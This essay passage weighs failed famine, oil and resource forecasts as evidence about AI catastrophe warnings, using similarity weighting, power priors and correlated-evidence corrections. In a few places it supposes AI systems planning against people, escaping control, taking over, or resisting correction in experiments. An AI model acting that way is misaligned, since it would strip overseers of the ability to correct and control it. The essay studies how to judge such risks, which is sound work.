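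The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *The Outside View isn't magic*, argued that disputes over reference classes end once people have an explanation for the pattern. His example was Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a minister rewards schools for test scores, the scores go up, but the children may learn nothing more. People who knew only that such schemes often fail could argue endlessly about whether a central bank's target for economic growth belongs with them, but understanding why they fail shows that it mostly doesn't. Schools control their own test scores, whereas no single shoe factory can noticeably change a whole economy's growth, so a factory has no reason to fake its sales.

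Apply this to famine and you get the strongest form of the case for separation: a disaster that didn't happen is evidence about AI only if whatever prevented it is present again. Better crops and smaller families do nothing about a computer, so a critic has to point to something more general, such as people's habit of noticing trouble and fixing it. Those who want separate classes give four reasons why that might not work as well on AI:

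- Scarce food becomes expensive, which pays farmers to grow more, but there may be no such payment for making AI safe.
- A shortage doesn't plan against the people trying to end it, and an AI system might.
- Farmers who lose one harvest can try again the next year, while people who lose control of a powerful AI may not get another try.
- Populations grow over decades, and AI could become much more dangerous within months.

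Armstrong himself points to a gap in this argument, though. Comparisons across very different subjects can still be valid when they concern human bias, because they only require people to be biased in the same way each time. If alarmed experts tend to exaggerate, they could do so about software as well as wheat. Separating the dangers therefore doesn't answer Recht's complaint about method.

### Every forecast had its special reason

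Hanson anticipated these arguments. In 2008, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, he wrote that people keep trusting their detailed knowledge of a case even after learning that past cases predict better, and that they usually justify this by explaining why the present case is exceptional. He cited the dotcom boom, when the old rules supposedly didn't apply, but promised to listen with "a wary open mind".

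People who pool the forecasts can make the same complaint about the four differences, since every failed forecast had a mechanism that seemed special at the time. Coal seams were in fact running down in the nineteenth century, and the population of the 1960s was growing faster than any before it. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* added that things which look alike often work alike, so a resemblance deserves some weight until someone finds a sign that the causes differ. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), Yudkowsky told Hanson that people tend to choose their analogies after deciding what the result ought to be. People on Yudkowsky's side can choose their differences in the same way.

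I think the reply is partly right. The CFC warning also rested on a special mechanism, a chain of reactions high in the atmosphere that few people had heard of, and it was correct. If true and false warnings both come with a special reason, having one shouldn't count for or against a warning.

People who separate the two kinds of claim should worry about how closely their reasons resemble Ehrlich's. He considered larger harvests, the remedy that ended up working, and judged them too weak. Anyone who says that markets, second chances or human ingenuity will be too weak to deal with AI is making the same sort of judgement, and needs better evidence than he had.

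## The case for letting one inform the other at a discount

Someone who finds both arguments partly right can count the failed famine forecasts as evidence about AI, but as weaker evidence than a failed AI forecast would be. Similarly, a builder's record on bathrooms is some evidence of how well he will remodel a kitchen, though weaker evidence than his record on kitchens. The main difficulty is deciding how much to discount the famine forecasts.

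### Similarity by degrees

Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, consider a woman named Mary who is deciding whether to have an operation and asks her doctor how often it succeeds. The doctor has plenty of records, but the patients in them differ from Mary in age, weight and blood pressure. If he ignores the differences, his figure comes from many people who are not much like her. If he insists on a perfect match, he may have nobody left. Even two tosses of one coin differ in some way, so every case is unique to a degree, and the doctor's real question is how similar each past patient is. He can give each one a weight and calculate

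probability of success = total weight of past successes / total weight of all past cases

Suppose he has three records. Two patients were very like Mary, so each gets a weight of 1, and one of them recovered. The third, who also recovered, was much older and gets a weight of 0.5. The estimated chance of recovery is 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%.

*Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* (Billot, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) points out that this formula covers everything between two familiar methods. Equal weights give the ordinary base rate, which is full pooling. If only exact matches get weight, the result is the frequency in the narrowest class, which Reichenbach advised using.

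The formula has two weaknesses that matter for AI. First, it gives a probability of zero to anything that has never happened. This matters little to a doctor with thousands of records, but nobody should put the chance of human extinction at zero because it hasn't happened yet. Second, the formula can't extrapolate a trend. Gilboa and colleagues imagine an event that happened in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of cases at levels one to four of some variable. Most people would guess 50% at level five, but no weighted average of those cases can exceed 40%. If technology's power to destroy keeps growing, as Landau-Taylor believes, any weighted average of past cases will underestimate the risk.

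### De Finetti's two coins

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out when a person can learn about one case by counting others. Suppose a homeowner thinks that, for three kitchen projects, "late, late, on time" is exactly as likely as "late, on time, late" or "on time, late, late". If she thinks order makes no difference to the probability of any other pattern either, for any number of projects, she treats the projects as *exchangeable*. She can then ignore which projects were late and count only how many were.

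If she treats the kitchens as exchangeable, each late one makes her expect more late ones. De Finetti proved that a person who treats an endless series of cases as exchangeable reasons as if there were a fixed but unknown rate of lateness and she learned a little about it from each case. Much of Bayesian statistics builds on this idea, as *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) describes. Exchangeability is a judgment, though, so two people can disagree about it without either making a mathematical error.

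De Finetti extended the idea in *On the condition of partial exchangeability* (1971), the English version of a paper from 1938. If two coins look identical, it makes sense to count all their tosses together. If they are completely different, tosses of one give us no information about the other. If they look similar but not identical, tosses of one should change what we expect of the other, but less than the other's own tosses would. Partial pooling expresses this last judgment in numbers.

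We don't yet know whether the AI warnings are right, so we can judge them only by how the famine forecasts turned out or by examining the arguments and evidence for the AI warnings.

### An illustrative estimate

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the method works. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, about as firmly as if she had seen ten similar cases, two of which ended in catastrophe. Statisticians write this as Beta(2, 8). *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* explains how to read the two numbers as counts of events and non-events. The estimate is the number of events divided by the total, 2/10.

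She then learns of 20 forecasts of catastrophe, such as Ehrlich's dated famines, that all failed. If she counts each one fully, she has 2 catastrophes in 30 cases, or 6.7%. If she counts each one at a weight *a* between 0 and 1, her estimate becomes

2 / (10 + 20a)

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If the true rate of catastrophe is p, the chance that 20 separate forecasts all fail is (1 − p)^20. Raising that to the power a gives (1 − p)^(20a), the chance that 20a forecasts all fail. At a = 0 she ignores the forecasts and her estimate stays at 20%. It falls to 16.7% at a = 0.1 and to 10% at a = 0.5.

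Medical researchers use the same method, called a *power prior*, to add patients from an old trial to a new one. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* interprets the weight the same way, so 100 old patients at a weight of 0.3 count as 30. Bordley (2011), in *Using Bayes' Rule to Update an Event's Probabilities*, had a similar aim for business decisions, such as when a company guesses about a new product from the sales of products that only partly resemble it.

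With full pooling, this person still puts the risk at about one in fifteen. She would need 190 failed forecasts, all counted fully, to get down to 1%. A sceptic who puts the risk at one in a thousand must therefore have started with a different estimate, or with much less confidence in the same one.

The result depends heavily on how firmly she holds her 20%. Suppose it is a hunch, worth one past case instead of ten. Full pooling then lowers it to just under 1%. If it is worth a hundred cases, full pooling lowers it only to 16.7%. Two people can therefore both start at 20%, agree about the famine forecasts, and end up with estimates that differ by a factor of more than seventeen. People who publish a probability of doom seldom say how much evidence it would take to change it.

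The example also assumes that all 20 forecasts failed. A fair sample of past warnings would probably include some that came true, such as the warning about CFCs. With one success among the 20 and a weight of 0.5, her estimate would be 12.5% instead of 10%. With four successes, it would stay at 20% whatever weight she chose, because four in 20 is the rate she started with. The choice of which forecasts to include can therefore affect her estimate as much as the choice of discount.

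### Twenty forecasts or two

The forecasts of resource collapse, counted so far as separate failures, were not independent, because the people who made them read one another's books and used many of the same figures. If Gita Sen is right, they also made the same mistake of leaving out how people would respond. Similarly, a homeowner who hears that 20 kitchens ran late, and then finds out that they were all waiting for one bankrupt supplier, has learned about only one supplier.

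Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If every pair among n cases has a correlation of r, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if the cases were independent. The n cases are therefore worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For 20 forecasts that is 20 / (1 + 19r). If r is 0, they are worth the full 20, and if r is 1, they are worth one. At r = 0.5 they are worth 1.9, and even full pooling leaves the estimate at about 17%. The correction is only approximate for yes-or-no outcomes like these, but it shows how quickly the evidence shrinks:

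| Weight on each forecast | Independent (r = 0) | Weakly related (r = 0.1) | Strongly related (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| a = 0.1 | 16.7% | 18.7% | 19.6% |
| a = 0.5 | 10% | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| a = 1 | 6.7% | 11.8% | 16.8% |

Adding more forecasts hardly helps. At r = 0.5, a thousand of them are worth slightly less than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the upper limits on the information dependent sources can provide "tend to be remarkably low". Long lists of scares like Lewis's are therefore weaker evidence than they seem if the scares have a common cause. The same goes for long lists of worried AI researchers, many of whom have read the same few arguments.

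A critic could answer that all 20 failures had a common cause, a bad habit that AI forecasters share. But that argument no longer depends on the number of failures, because a single well-understood one would support it just as well.

Gilboa and colleagues describe a worse kind of dependence, in which one case changes the next. Their example is an investor who wants to know the chance of another war in the Middle East. Armies and governments learned lessons from past wars there that affect whether they will fight again, so counting those wars may be completely misleading. Warnings about AI may have changed the danger too, since, by Landau-Taylor's account, predictions of superintelligence inspired people to found AI companies. Changing a or r doesn't correct for this. Gilboa and colleagues know of no satisfactory way to assign an objective probability in such cases, so the percentages in the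 table are what one imaginary person should conclude from her own assumptions, not measurements of the risk from AI.

### What an unreliable alarm is worth

When the question is whether to trust the people giving the warning, Bayes' rule applies directly. Suppose someone has studied AI for herself and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and then hears a famous expert sound the alarm. An uninformative alarm leaves her at 10%. But suppose that past alarms were twice as common before real dangers as before false ones, with experts sounding one in 60% of the real cases and in 30% of the others. Then her estimate should rise to

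(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 18%

A worthless alarm gives her no reason to go below 10%. To lower her estimate, alarms would have to be less common before real dangers than before false ones. If they were half as common, she should go down to about 5%. That could happen if officials quietly dealt with the real dangers and only imaginary ones made it into bestsellers. But a critic would have to argue that this is what actually happens, and a list of false alarms doesn't show that.

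People with very different starting points could in principle agree on how strongly the evidence supports a claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem*, they need only agree on how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. In practice, nobody has the counts needed to estimate those probabilities.

The 6.7% estimate from full pooling is the chance of a catastrophe *given that experts have warned of it*. Unless such warnings are evidence against a catastrophe, the chance without them can't be higher. Anyone who accepts 6.7% must therefore think that AI would look no more dangerous than that to someone who had never heard warnings like Yudkowsky's.

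The source of an estimate matters a lot. If someone believes in a 20% risk only because experts told her, and she then learns that those experts can't tell real dangers from false ones, she should go back to whatever she thought before. Many people had no view before, and the famine comparison may weaken their estimates considerably. It has much less effect on someone who checked the arguments herself, unless it also gives her a reason to think she checked them badly.

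### Averaging several reference classes

Freitas-Groff more ambitiously tried to combine many classes into one starting estimate. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, awarded his paper a second prize of $37,500 in a contest for essays on AI. Besides animal species, inventions and known threats such as asteroids, he looked at accidents with existing AI systems, defective products, and the power of governments and companies over individuals. He weighted the classes mostly by intuition and gave animal species the most weight.

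Freitas-Groff's three figures for species show how much the estimate depends on judgments of similarity. About half of all large animal species died out around the time humans arrived. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and as far as he knows the other seven haven't driven anything extinct. Averaged over the great apes, the figure drops to 6.25%, and over about 450 species of primate, it drops to 0.11%. So someone who thinks AI will be to us as humans were to mammoths gets a much higher figure than someone who thinks it will be more like the arrival of a new gibbon species.

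Freitas-Groff then had to average the classes, and the result depended heavily on the method. For extinction within 50 years, the arithmetic mean of his classes is 3.75% and the geometric mean is 0.032%, less than a hundredth as much. An arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by how many there are, while a geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root. For two estimates of 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%. The highest estimate largely determines the arithmetic mean, while very low estimates greatly reduce the geometric mean. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaced zeros with the next lowest figure.

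Which average is better depends on why the classes disagree. If we think one class is the right guide but don't know which, we should use the arithmetic mean, because a 50% chance that the risk is 10% makes the overall risk at least 5%. The geometric mean makes more sense if each class gives a rough estimate of the same quantity, too high or too low by some factor. Asteroids and mammoths don't look much like two rough estimates of one quantity, so the arithmetic mean seems more reasonable here. But anyone who dislikes the result can change it by arguing about which classes belong on the list. The choice of average also changes the answer more than a hundredfold here, compared with the threefold change from no pooling to full pooling in the invented example.

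Freitas-Groff puts the overall chance of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He concludes that the danger is too likely to dismiss as a tiny chance of something enormous, but that most of his classes don't support odds of doom above 50%. His estimates of the share of human resources that AI would come to control are much higher, between 5% and 60%. This outcome is closer to what people who warn of gradual disempowerment have in mind, but the figures look less reliable. For one of the classes behind them, he reports an average of 30.5% and a minimum of 34.3%, which is impossible because an average can't be lower than the minimum. He calls the exercise rough and encourages readers to adjust the results.

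None of his reference classes contains the famine forecasts. He considers claimed causes of extinction, but keeps only those whose risk someone has estimated from data. A critic could fairly object that this leaves out the most embarrassing cases. Adding them would require deciding how much weight to give them.

### Scepticism with room for error

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, comes close to the middle view without using this arithmetic. He discusses what he calls the superintelligence perspective, the belief that AI will soon automate its own development, become far more capable than any human and transform the world within a few years. He is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, who doubt this partly because "crazy things rarely happen", so a claim this extraordinary should start with a low probability. This in effect puts the claim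 in a very wide reference class of predictions of sudden, enormous change.

Williams doesn't think the reference class settles the question. He thinks responsible sceptics must accept how fast AI is improving, and he knows of no decisive argument for scepticism, so they have to allow that the believers might be right. He says this possibility should weigh heavily in what societies decide to do. He also thinks the believers are right about the direction, and that the best sceptical arguments show only that they are wrong about speed and scale.

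He supports this partly with the believers' record. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a group of forecasters with a proven record gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did so in July 2025. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, wrote a scenario for the following five years, which Williams says has held up surprisingly well.

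This evidence is closer than anything about famine because it comes from people making predictions about AI, some of whom are now giving the warnings. On the middle view, it should get more weight than Ehrlich's record. But two examples that Williams picked after the fact can't prove much, for the same reason that one story about coffee can't. They also concern what AI can do, not whether it will kill anybody. Ehrlich was also right about the trend, since he expected the population to keep growing fast and it has more than doubled since he wrote. He was wrong about what would happen to all those people. A good record on capabilities gives us more reason to expect very powerful machines, but it only slightly supports a forecast of what they will do to us.

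### Who chooses the weight?

Critics of partial pooling can object that choosing the weight *a* means settling the whole dispute in advance. Someone who already thinks AI is just another scare will choose 1, someone who thinks it is unprecedented will choose 0, and the formula will give each of them the answer they started with. Gilboa and colleagues raise this objection to their own method, which they say may seem only to replace the question of which probability to use with the question of which similarity to use.

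They call that replacement "a step forward" because similarity can be estimated from data. A hospital can try different weights for traits such as age and height, use them to predict each past patient's outcome from all the others, and keep the weights that give the smallest errors. It might find that age matters a lot and height hardly at all, without asking any doctor's opinion.

That doesn't work for AI, because it requires cases whose outcomes are known. Billot and colleagues say that their mathematics doesn't help in choosing the similarities. Even in medicine, the main criticism of the power prior is that the weight is hard to choose, and medical researchers can compare their old patients with new ones. The nearest substitute for AI would be to test how well failed warnings in one field have predicted failure in another. The warning about CFCs would be one such test, but one test isn't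 enough to set a weight.

A better, more modest reply is that the formula helps people identify what they disagree about, even if it doesn't settle the dispute. At present, one person says that Ehrlich was wrong, another says that AI is different, and they repeat themselves. With the formula, they might discover that they both give the forecasts half weight, and that one ends at 10% and the other at 18% because they disagree about whether the forecasts failed independently. They could look into that by reading what the forecasters wrote. Recht would probably answer that decimals make a guess look more scientific than it is, which would be a fair objection if anyone quoted the 16.7% as a finding.

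A single weight is probably too crude, because track record and event frequency depend on different kinds of similarity. Someone could reasonably use a high weight when judging how far to trust the forecasters and a low one when judging what protects us, if they can justify each.

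## Which resource forecasts failed, and what their failure shows

Some of the real resource forecasts failed badly, others were partly right, and the deadline for the forecast in *The Limits to Growth* is still decades away. People who cite these forecasts usually assume that all or nearly all of them failed, as all 20 forecasts of catastrophe did in the invented example of partial pooling.

### Forecasts with dates

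In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that Britain could not keep increasing its coal use and that this limit would slow its growth within a century. M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, forecast in 1956 that oil production would peak between 1965 and 1970 in the United States and around 2000 worldwide. The brothers William and Paul Paddock, an agronomist and a diplomat, put the date of their forecast in the title of *Famine 1975!* (1967), published a year before Ehrlich's book.

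| Forecaster | Year | Stated outcome | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jevons | 1865 | Dearer coal checks Britain's growth and threatens its industrial lead | About 1965 | Partly right: coal output peaked in 1913 and Britain lost its lead, but industry turned to other fuels and kept growing |
| Hubbert | 1956 | US oil production peaks | 1965–1970 | Right for decades: production peaked in 1970, but passed the old record in 2018 |
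| Hubbert | 1956 | World oil production peaks at about 12.5 billion barrels a year | About 2000 | Wrong: production in 2000 was more than twice that, and it has grown since |
| Paddock brothers | 1967 | Famine across much of the poor world | 1975 | Wrong: famines were local |
| Ehrlich | 1968 | Hundreds of millions of people starve | End of the 1970s, later the 1980s | Wrong: famines killed fewer than 9 million people from 1970 to 2022 |
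| Ehrlich | 1968 | The world death rate rises substantially | The same | Wrong: it fell |

Only the Paddocks and Ehrlich predicted mass death. Jevons expected a poorer Britain, and Hubbert thought nuclear power would replace oil. Hubbert made his world and American forecasts in the same paper by the same method, but a critic can cite the world figure and an admirer the American one, so how his method is judged depends heavily on which forecast is selected. The table leaves out Ehrlich's lost bet on metal prices and a 1960 formula under which the world's population would become infinite in November 2026.

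In his revised edition, Ehrlich wrote that at least ten million people, most of them children, would starve to death in each year of the 1970s. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, which concentrates on famines that killed more than 100,000 people, puts famine deaths at 9 million for the 53 years from 1970, fewer than Ehrlich expected in a single year. In the hundred years before 1970, famines had killed about 130 million people, roughly 30 million of them in China between 1959 and 1961.

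Ehrlich counted starvation deaths more broadly than famine statistics do, though. Famine statistics cover acute crises and leave out the slow effects of a poor diet. Ehrlich pointed out that starving people usually die of some disease, and he cited an estimate that 10 to 20 million people were already starving to death each year. By that count, his forecast of ten million wasn't an increase.

The death rate is a better test because it includes deaths from every cause. Ten million extra deaths a year among 4 billion people would have raised it by 2.5 per 1,000. Instead, it fell from 12 per 1,000 in 1968 to 8 in 2023, according to Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*. Nebel, Kling and colleagues noted in *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023) that the rate rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964, so it did not rise in any year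 of the two decades for which Ehrlich had forecast an increase.

Most of the famines that did occur had causes other than the one he gave. In Bangladesh in 1974, food prices soared although there was about as much food per person as before. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) includes one account in which floods made people expect a shortage, and their panic buying and speculation then created one. War and oppressive government now cause most of the deadliest famines. When the main cause is a bad harvest, as in Niger in 2005, relief agencies can usually prevent a large rise in deaths.

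Famine deaths have risen again recently. The World Peace Foundation counts as many for the latest five years of its data as it does for 1990 to 2000. But these deaths don't support Ehrlich's forecast, because an army stopping food from reaching a city is a different problem from the world having too many people to feed.

### The forecast that isn't due yet

In the standard run of World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, collapse comes around the middle of the twenty-first century. Turner (2008) pointed out in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* that every scenario in the book still had the world economy growing in 2000. Yet critics have said since 1972 that the book predicted collapse by 2000. In a 1972 review for the New York Times, three economists criticized the book for a claim that the world would run out of silver, tungsten and mercury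 within 40 years, though the book had clearly credited that claim to the US Bureau of Mines. Even the United Nations Environment Programme later repeated that the book had forecast collapse by 2000.

Jonah Sinick looked into the book for a project called "Can we know what to do about AI?". In *Notes on “The Limits to Growth” and surrounding material*, he reports that both critics and sympathizers had misrepresented it, and that it made few strong claims, if any. For example, he found that it discusses at length how scarcity encourages people to find substitutes, which some people believe it overlooked. It argues that even unlimited resources would not be enough, because using ever more of them would produce ever more pollution, and the last part of any pollution is extremely expensive to remove.

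The mistake is still common. Reason, in its 2026 obituary of Ehrlich, describes the book as a source of projections of "imminent" economic collapse.

The critics have a better case against the book's table of how long various minerals would last. In the table, if oil consumption kept growing by 3.9% a year, known reserves would run out in 20 years, and reserves five times as large would run out in 50. Turner complains that critics quote only the shorter times. But the 50 years have also passed, and there is plenty of oil left, partly because consumption grew more slowly than 3.9% a year. Although the table was arithmetic and not a forecast, anyone who had planned by it would have badly underestimated how long oil would last.

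### Matching a curve before it turns

Three studies have compared the book's World3 model with what has happened so far, and all of them report a fairly good match.

Turner compared eight variables with data for 1970 to 2000: population, birth rate, death rate, food, industrial output, services, resources and pollution. He tested three scenarios. The standard run continues past trends, "comprehensive technology" adds recycling, pollution control and higher crop yields, and "stabilized world" adds smaller families and limits on industrial growth. The standard run fitted best, with a typical error below 20% for every variable except the death rate. This was a fair test because the modelers had used only data up to 1970 to set up the model.

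However, that test covered only growth, not the collapse that the warning was about. In the standard run, collapse happens mainly because resources become harder to extract. World3 assumes that mining and drilling take 5% of industrial capital until about half of all resources are gone. The share then climbs steeply, reaching 60% when a quarter of the resources are left, and too little capital remains for farms and factories. Turner estimated that between 76% and 91% of resources were still in the ground in 2000, so the world had not reached the point where that share starts to climb steeply.

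The same goes for pollution. Turner measured it as atmospheric carbon dioxide above 300 parts per million, which by 2000 had grown to 2.7 times its 1970 value. In World3, pollution cuts life expectancy by 10% only when it reaches 40 times its 1970 level. The absence of such harm by 2000 is therefore consistent with the model's warning, but it is just as consistent with the warning being wrong.

Turner thought the match was stronger evidence than that. He argued that because the parts of World3 affect one another, a serious flaw in one would probably have caused visible errors in others. But a wrong assumption about what happens when resources run low can't cause errors until they run low. The model also got the population right even though its birth and death rates were both too high, because the two errors cancelled out. Turner accepted that fully confirming the model would require either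 the collapse itself or good independent evidence for its thresholds.

In *Update to limits to growth* (2021), Herrington used a later version of World3 and data up to about 2020. She added measures of human welfare and ecological footprint, bringing the total to ten variables. She also added a fourth scenario, which starts with twice the resources of the standard run and ends in collapse from pollution. This time the standard run was not among the best fits. Counting ties, comprehensive technology was a closest fit for seven variables, the double-resources scenario for six, the standard run for four, and the stabilized world for three.

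Of the two scenarios that fit best, double-resources ends in collapse and comprehensive technology ends in a moderate decline. The recent data were hardly enough to tell them apart. Food per person, for example, was between 10% and 15% below the real figure in all four scenarios, and Herrington's margin for a good fit was 20%. Comprehensive technology also assumes that pollution emissions fell by a tenth between 2000 and 2020, but carbon dioxide emissions rose. If a scenario can be among the best fits even though one of its main assumptions is false, a good fit is weak evidence that the rest of the scenario is true.

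Data like Herrington's are only weak evidence for collapse over a soft landing. Suppose someone thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, and judges that such data had a 60% chance of appearing if the world was heading for collapse and a 50% chance if it was heading for a soft landing. By Bayes' rule, the odds of collapse become 1.2 to 1, so her probability of collapse rises from 50% to about 55%. These numbers are invented, but when the paths to the two outcomes lie this close together, the ratio of the two chances can't be far from 1.

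Nebel and colleagues went further and had a computer adjust 35 of the model's parameters to fit eight sets of data, including population and industrial output. Before any adjustment, the standard run fitted slightly better than the double-resources scenario, the reverse of Herrington's ranking. The adjusted model's overall error was 18% lower than the standard run's, and it showed a collapse between 2024 and 2030 because resources ran out.

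The date is close enough to check, but the forecast is weak for several reasons. To fit the data, the computer raised the labour force's participation rate from 75% to 102%, which is impossible, and lengthened the delay before pollution takes effect, from 20 years to more than 110. Nebel and colleagues warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable, and that the equations hold only while the curves are rising, since people would rearrange their economies during a collapse. In their data, growth in industrial output had slowed, but there was no visible turning point.

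Resources and pollution cause the collapse in World3, and they are also the hardest variables to check, as Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) noted when they recalibrated the model. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025) is therefore too generous in concluding that the later comparisons have largely overturned the early criticisms. Guliyeva and colleagues seem sympathetic to World3, but they also misreport Nebel's collapse as coming fifty years later than in the original, when only the peak in pollution does.

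### How to score a forecast that isn't due

Before pooling resource forecasts with AI warnings, a critic needs to know how many of the forecasts have failed. A disaster that hasn't happened counts against a forecaster only to the extent that she expected it by now. Ehrlich was close to certain that disaster would come in the 1970s, so he loses almost all his credibility. Someone who in 1972 predicted a collapse around 2050 might have put the chance of it happening by 2026 at only 2%, so she loses hardly any. In the invented example, 20 failures lowered a 20% estimate to 6.7%. If ten of the 20 forecasts had not yet been due, the estimate would have fallen only to 10%.

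By the same rule, a forecaster who never gives a date can't cite the absence of a refutation as support. Ehrlich's claims became harder to refute over time. In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) wrote that the original book's "basic message" was even more important than it had been forty years earlier. The message that population growth matters may well be true, but it is a different claim from the forecast of hundreds of millions of deaths and doesn't vindicate that forecast.

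Jevons and Hubbert are also hard to classify, because each made a chain of claims and only some of them failed. Jevons was right that Britain's coal production would stop growing. He knew about petroleum but thought its supply much too limited to replace coal. Scoring him simply as wrong hides where in the chain he made his mistake, which is the most useful part of the case. An AI warning is also a chain of claims, that machines will become capable, escape control and cause mass death, and any of those claims could be wrong. Some people also credit the population warnings with prompting the crop research and family planning that prevented famine. If they are right, even Ehrlich's failed forecast is ambiguous.

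### Two books, one mistake

The forecasts by the Paddocks and Ehrlich are close to being a single failure. Both books appeared just after the bad harvests of 1965 and 1966, which, by Ehrlich's account, wiped out a decade of progress in poor countries' food production. Ehrlich also endorsed the Paddocks' plan for deciding which hungry countries should get American food. Both forecasts failed when harvests recovered and new crop varieties spread. Because the two forecasts were not independent, the second failure adds little evidence to the first.

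Jevons wrote a century before the famine books of the 1960s, about a different resource and with different figures. If he too underestimated what people would do once a resource became scarce, the two cases together are some evidence of a general habit among forecasters of scarcity, and better evidence than a dozen famine books from the same few years would be.

World3's successes overlap in the same way. Herrington took one of her two estimates of remaining resources from Turner's work, and Nebel and colleagues adopted several of Herrington's data sets. All three studies used versions of one model. Their agreement that the world is still heading for trouble is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three teams with separate models would be.

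### Who would record a correct forecast?

Even if Ehrlich had been right, most people would have survived. Two hundred million deaths would have been about 6% of the world's population in 1968. World3's standard run ends with a steep fall in population, not extinction, although one textbook that Turner quotes says otherwise.

Nobody, by contrast, could record a correct forecast of extinction. To see how much that matters, suppose that over the centuries people have made five such forecasts, and that each had a 20% chance of coming true. Humanity would have survived all five with probability

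0.8^5 ≈ 33%

Anyone alive to look back would find five false alarms. They would find exactly the same if the chance had been zero each time.

Philosophers disagree about whether survival tells us anything. An observer on another planet who saw that humanity was still here could treat it as ordinary evidence, favouring the harmless forecasts over the dangerous ones by three to one. If she began undecided, she would end up 75% confident that they were harmless. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people on Earth can't reason so simply, because they could never have observed humanity's extinction, and that they will tend to underestimate such dangers. Teruji Thomas has since argued against this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. If he is right, people on Earth can draw the same conclusion as the distant observer, but five false alarms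 would still favour the harmless forecasts by only three to one, which is far less than a success rate of zero seems to imply.

This makes famine forecasts better evidence for critics of AI warnings than a list of failed prophecies about the end of the world. But the forecasts concern disasters that humanity survives, so anyone who uses them to judge predictions of extinction has to explain why the same forecasting mistakes would apply there too.

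The lack of witnesses affects some AI-risk claims more than others. People would survive gradual disempowerment, so they could in principle notice that the warning was coming true. They could also check for its early stages, such as governments becoming less responsive as they depend less on workers and taxpayers. Those who predict a takeover can make smaller, testable predictions too, such as how often AI systems will resist correction in experiments before any system could resist it successfully outside them.

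## Whether both rest on the same extrapolated growth

Critics who compare resource forecasts with AI warnings most often point to the growth curves. Both kinds of prediction extend an accelerating trend until something terrible happens, and Recht considers this their shared mistake. But a forecast has other parts besides its growth curve, and the resource forecasts are old enough to check which part was wrong.

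### How long a reserve lasts

Suppose the world has enough copper for s years if it uses the same amount every year. If u is the amount it uses each year now, the reserve is s × u. If use grows continuously at a rate g, the total used after t years is

u × (e^(g t) − 1) / g

The copper runs out when that total equals s × u. Cancelling u and solving for t gives

t = ln(1 + g s) / g

Meadows and colleagues printed this formula in a note to their table of minerals. For copper, they took known reserves of 308 million tons, enough for 36 years at the current rate of use, and assumed use growing 4.6% a year. So g s is 0.046 × 36, or 1.656. The natural logarithm of 1 + 1.656 is about 0.977, and dividing that by 0.046 gives 21 years, as in the book. Five times as much copper would last only 48 years. When g s is large, multiplying the reserve by m adds only about ln(m) / g years.

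By this arithmetic, copper would have run out in about 1991, or in about 2018 with the larger reserve. Assuming slower growth would hardly have improved the forecast. At 2.3% growth a year, 308 million tons would have lasted 26 years instead of 21. With no growth at all, it would have lasted 36 years, until about 2006. That amount could have lasted until 2026 only if people had started using less copper each year.

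The main error was therefore to treat the reserve as fixed. A reserve is the ore that companies have found and can mine at a profit, so it grows when they explore or learn to use poorer ore. The US Geological Survey now puts copper reserves at roughly a billion tons, about three times the 1970 figure, despite half a century of mining.

Meadows and colleagues knew the table was crude. They wrote that actual supplies would depend on much more complicated factors, and they built a separate model with rising prices, better mining technology and substitutes. For a resource like chromium, with reserves that would last about 400 years at constant use, the simple formula gave 95 years and the fuller model gave 125. Doubling the reserve added only another 20 years. But they also called the formula's result "the probable lifetime of each resource" if growth continued, which readers could easily take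 as a forecast.

### The formula that reached infinity

A more extreme growth curve came from Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, who published it in *Science* in 1960 with two colleagues. They collected 24 estimates of the world's population from the time of Christ to 1958. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. Von Foerster thought people were different because they communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. He let the growth rate rise with the population N:

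dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

In exponential growth, the rate stays the same. Here it keeps rising, and N reaches infinity on a definite date. The best fit had k at 0.99, which makes the growth rate almost proportional to the population, and gave

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, and von Foerster's birthday was also 13 November. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Newsweek that the exact date was a joke and that the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way (Gibbs 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

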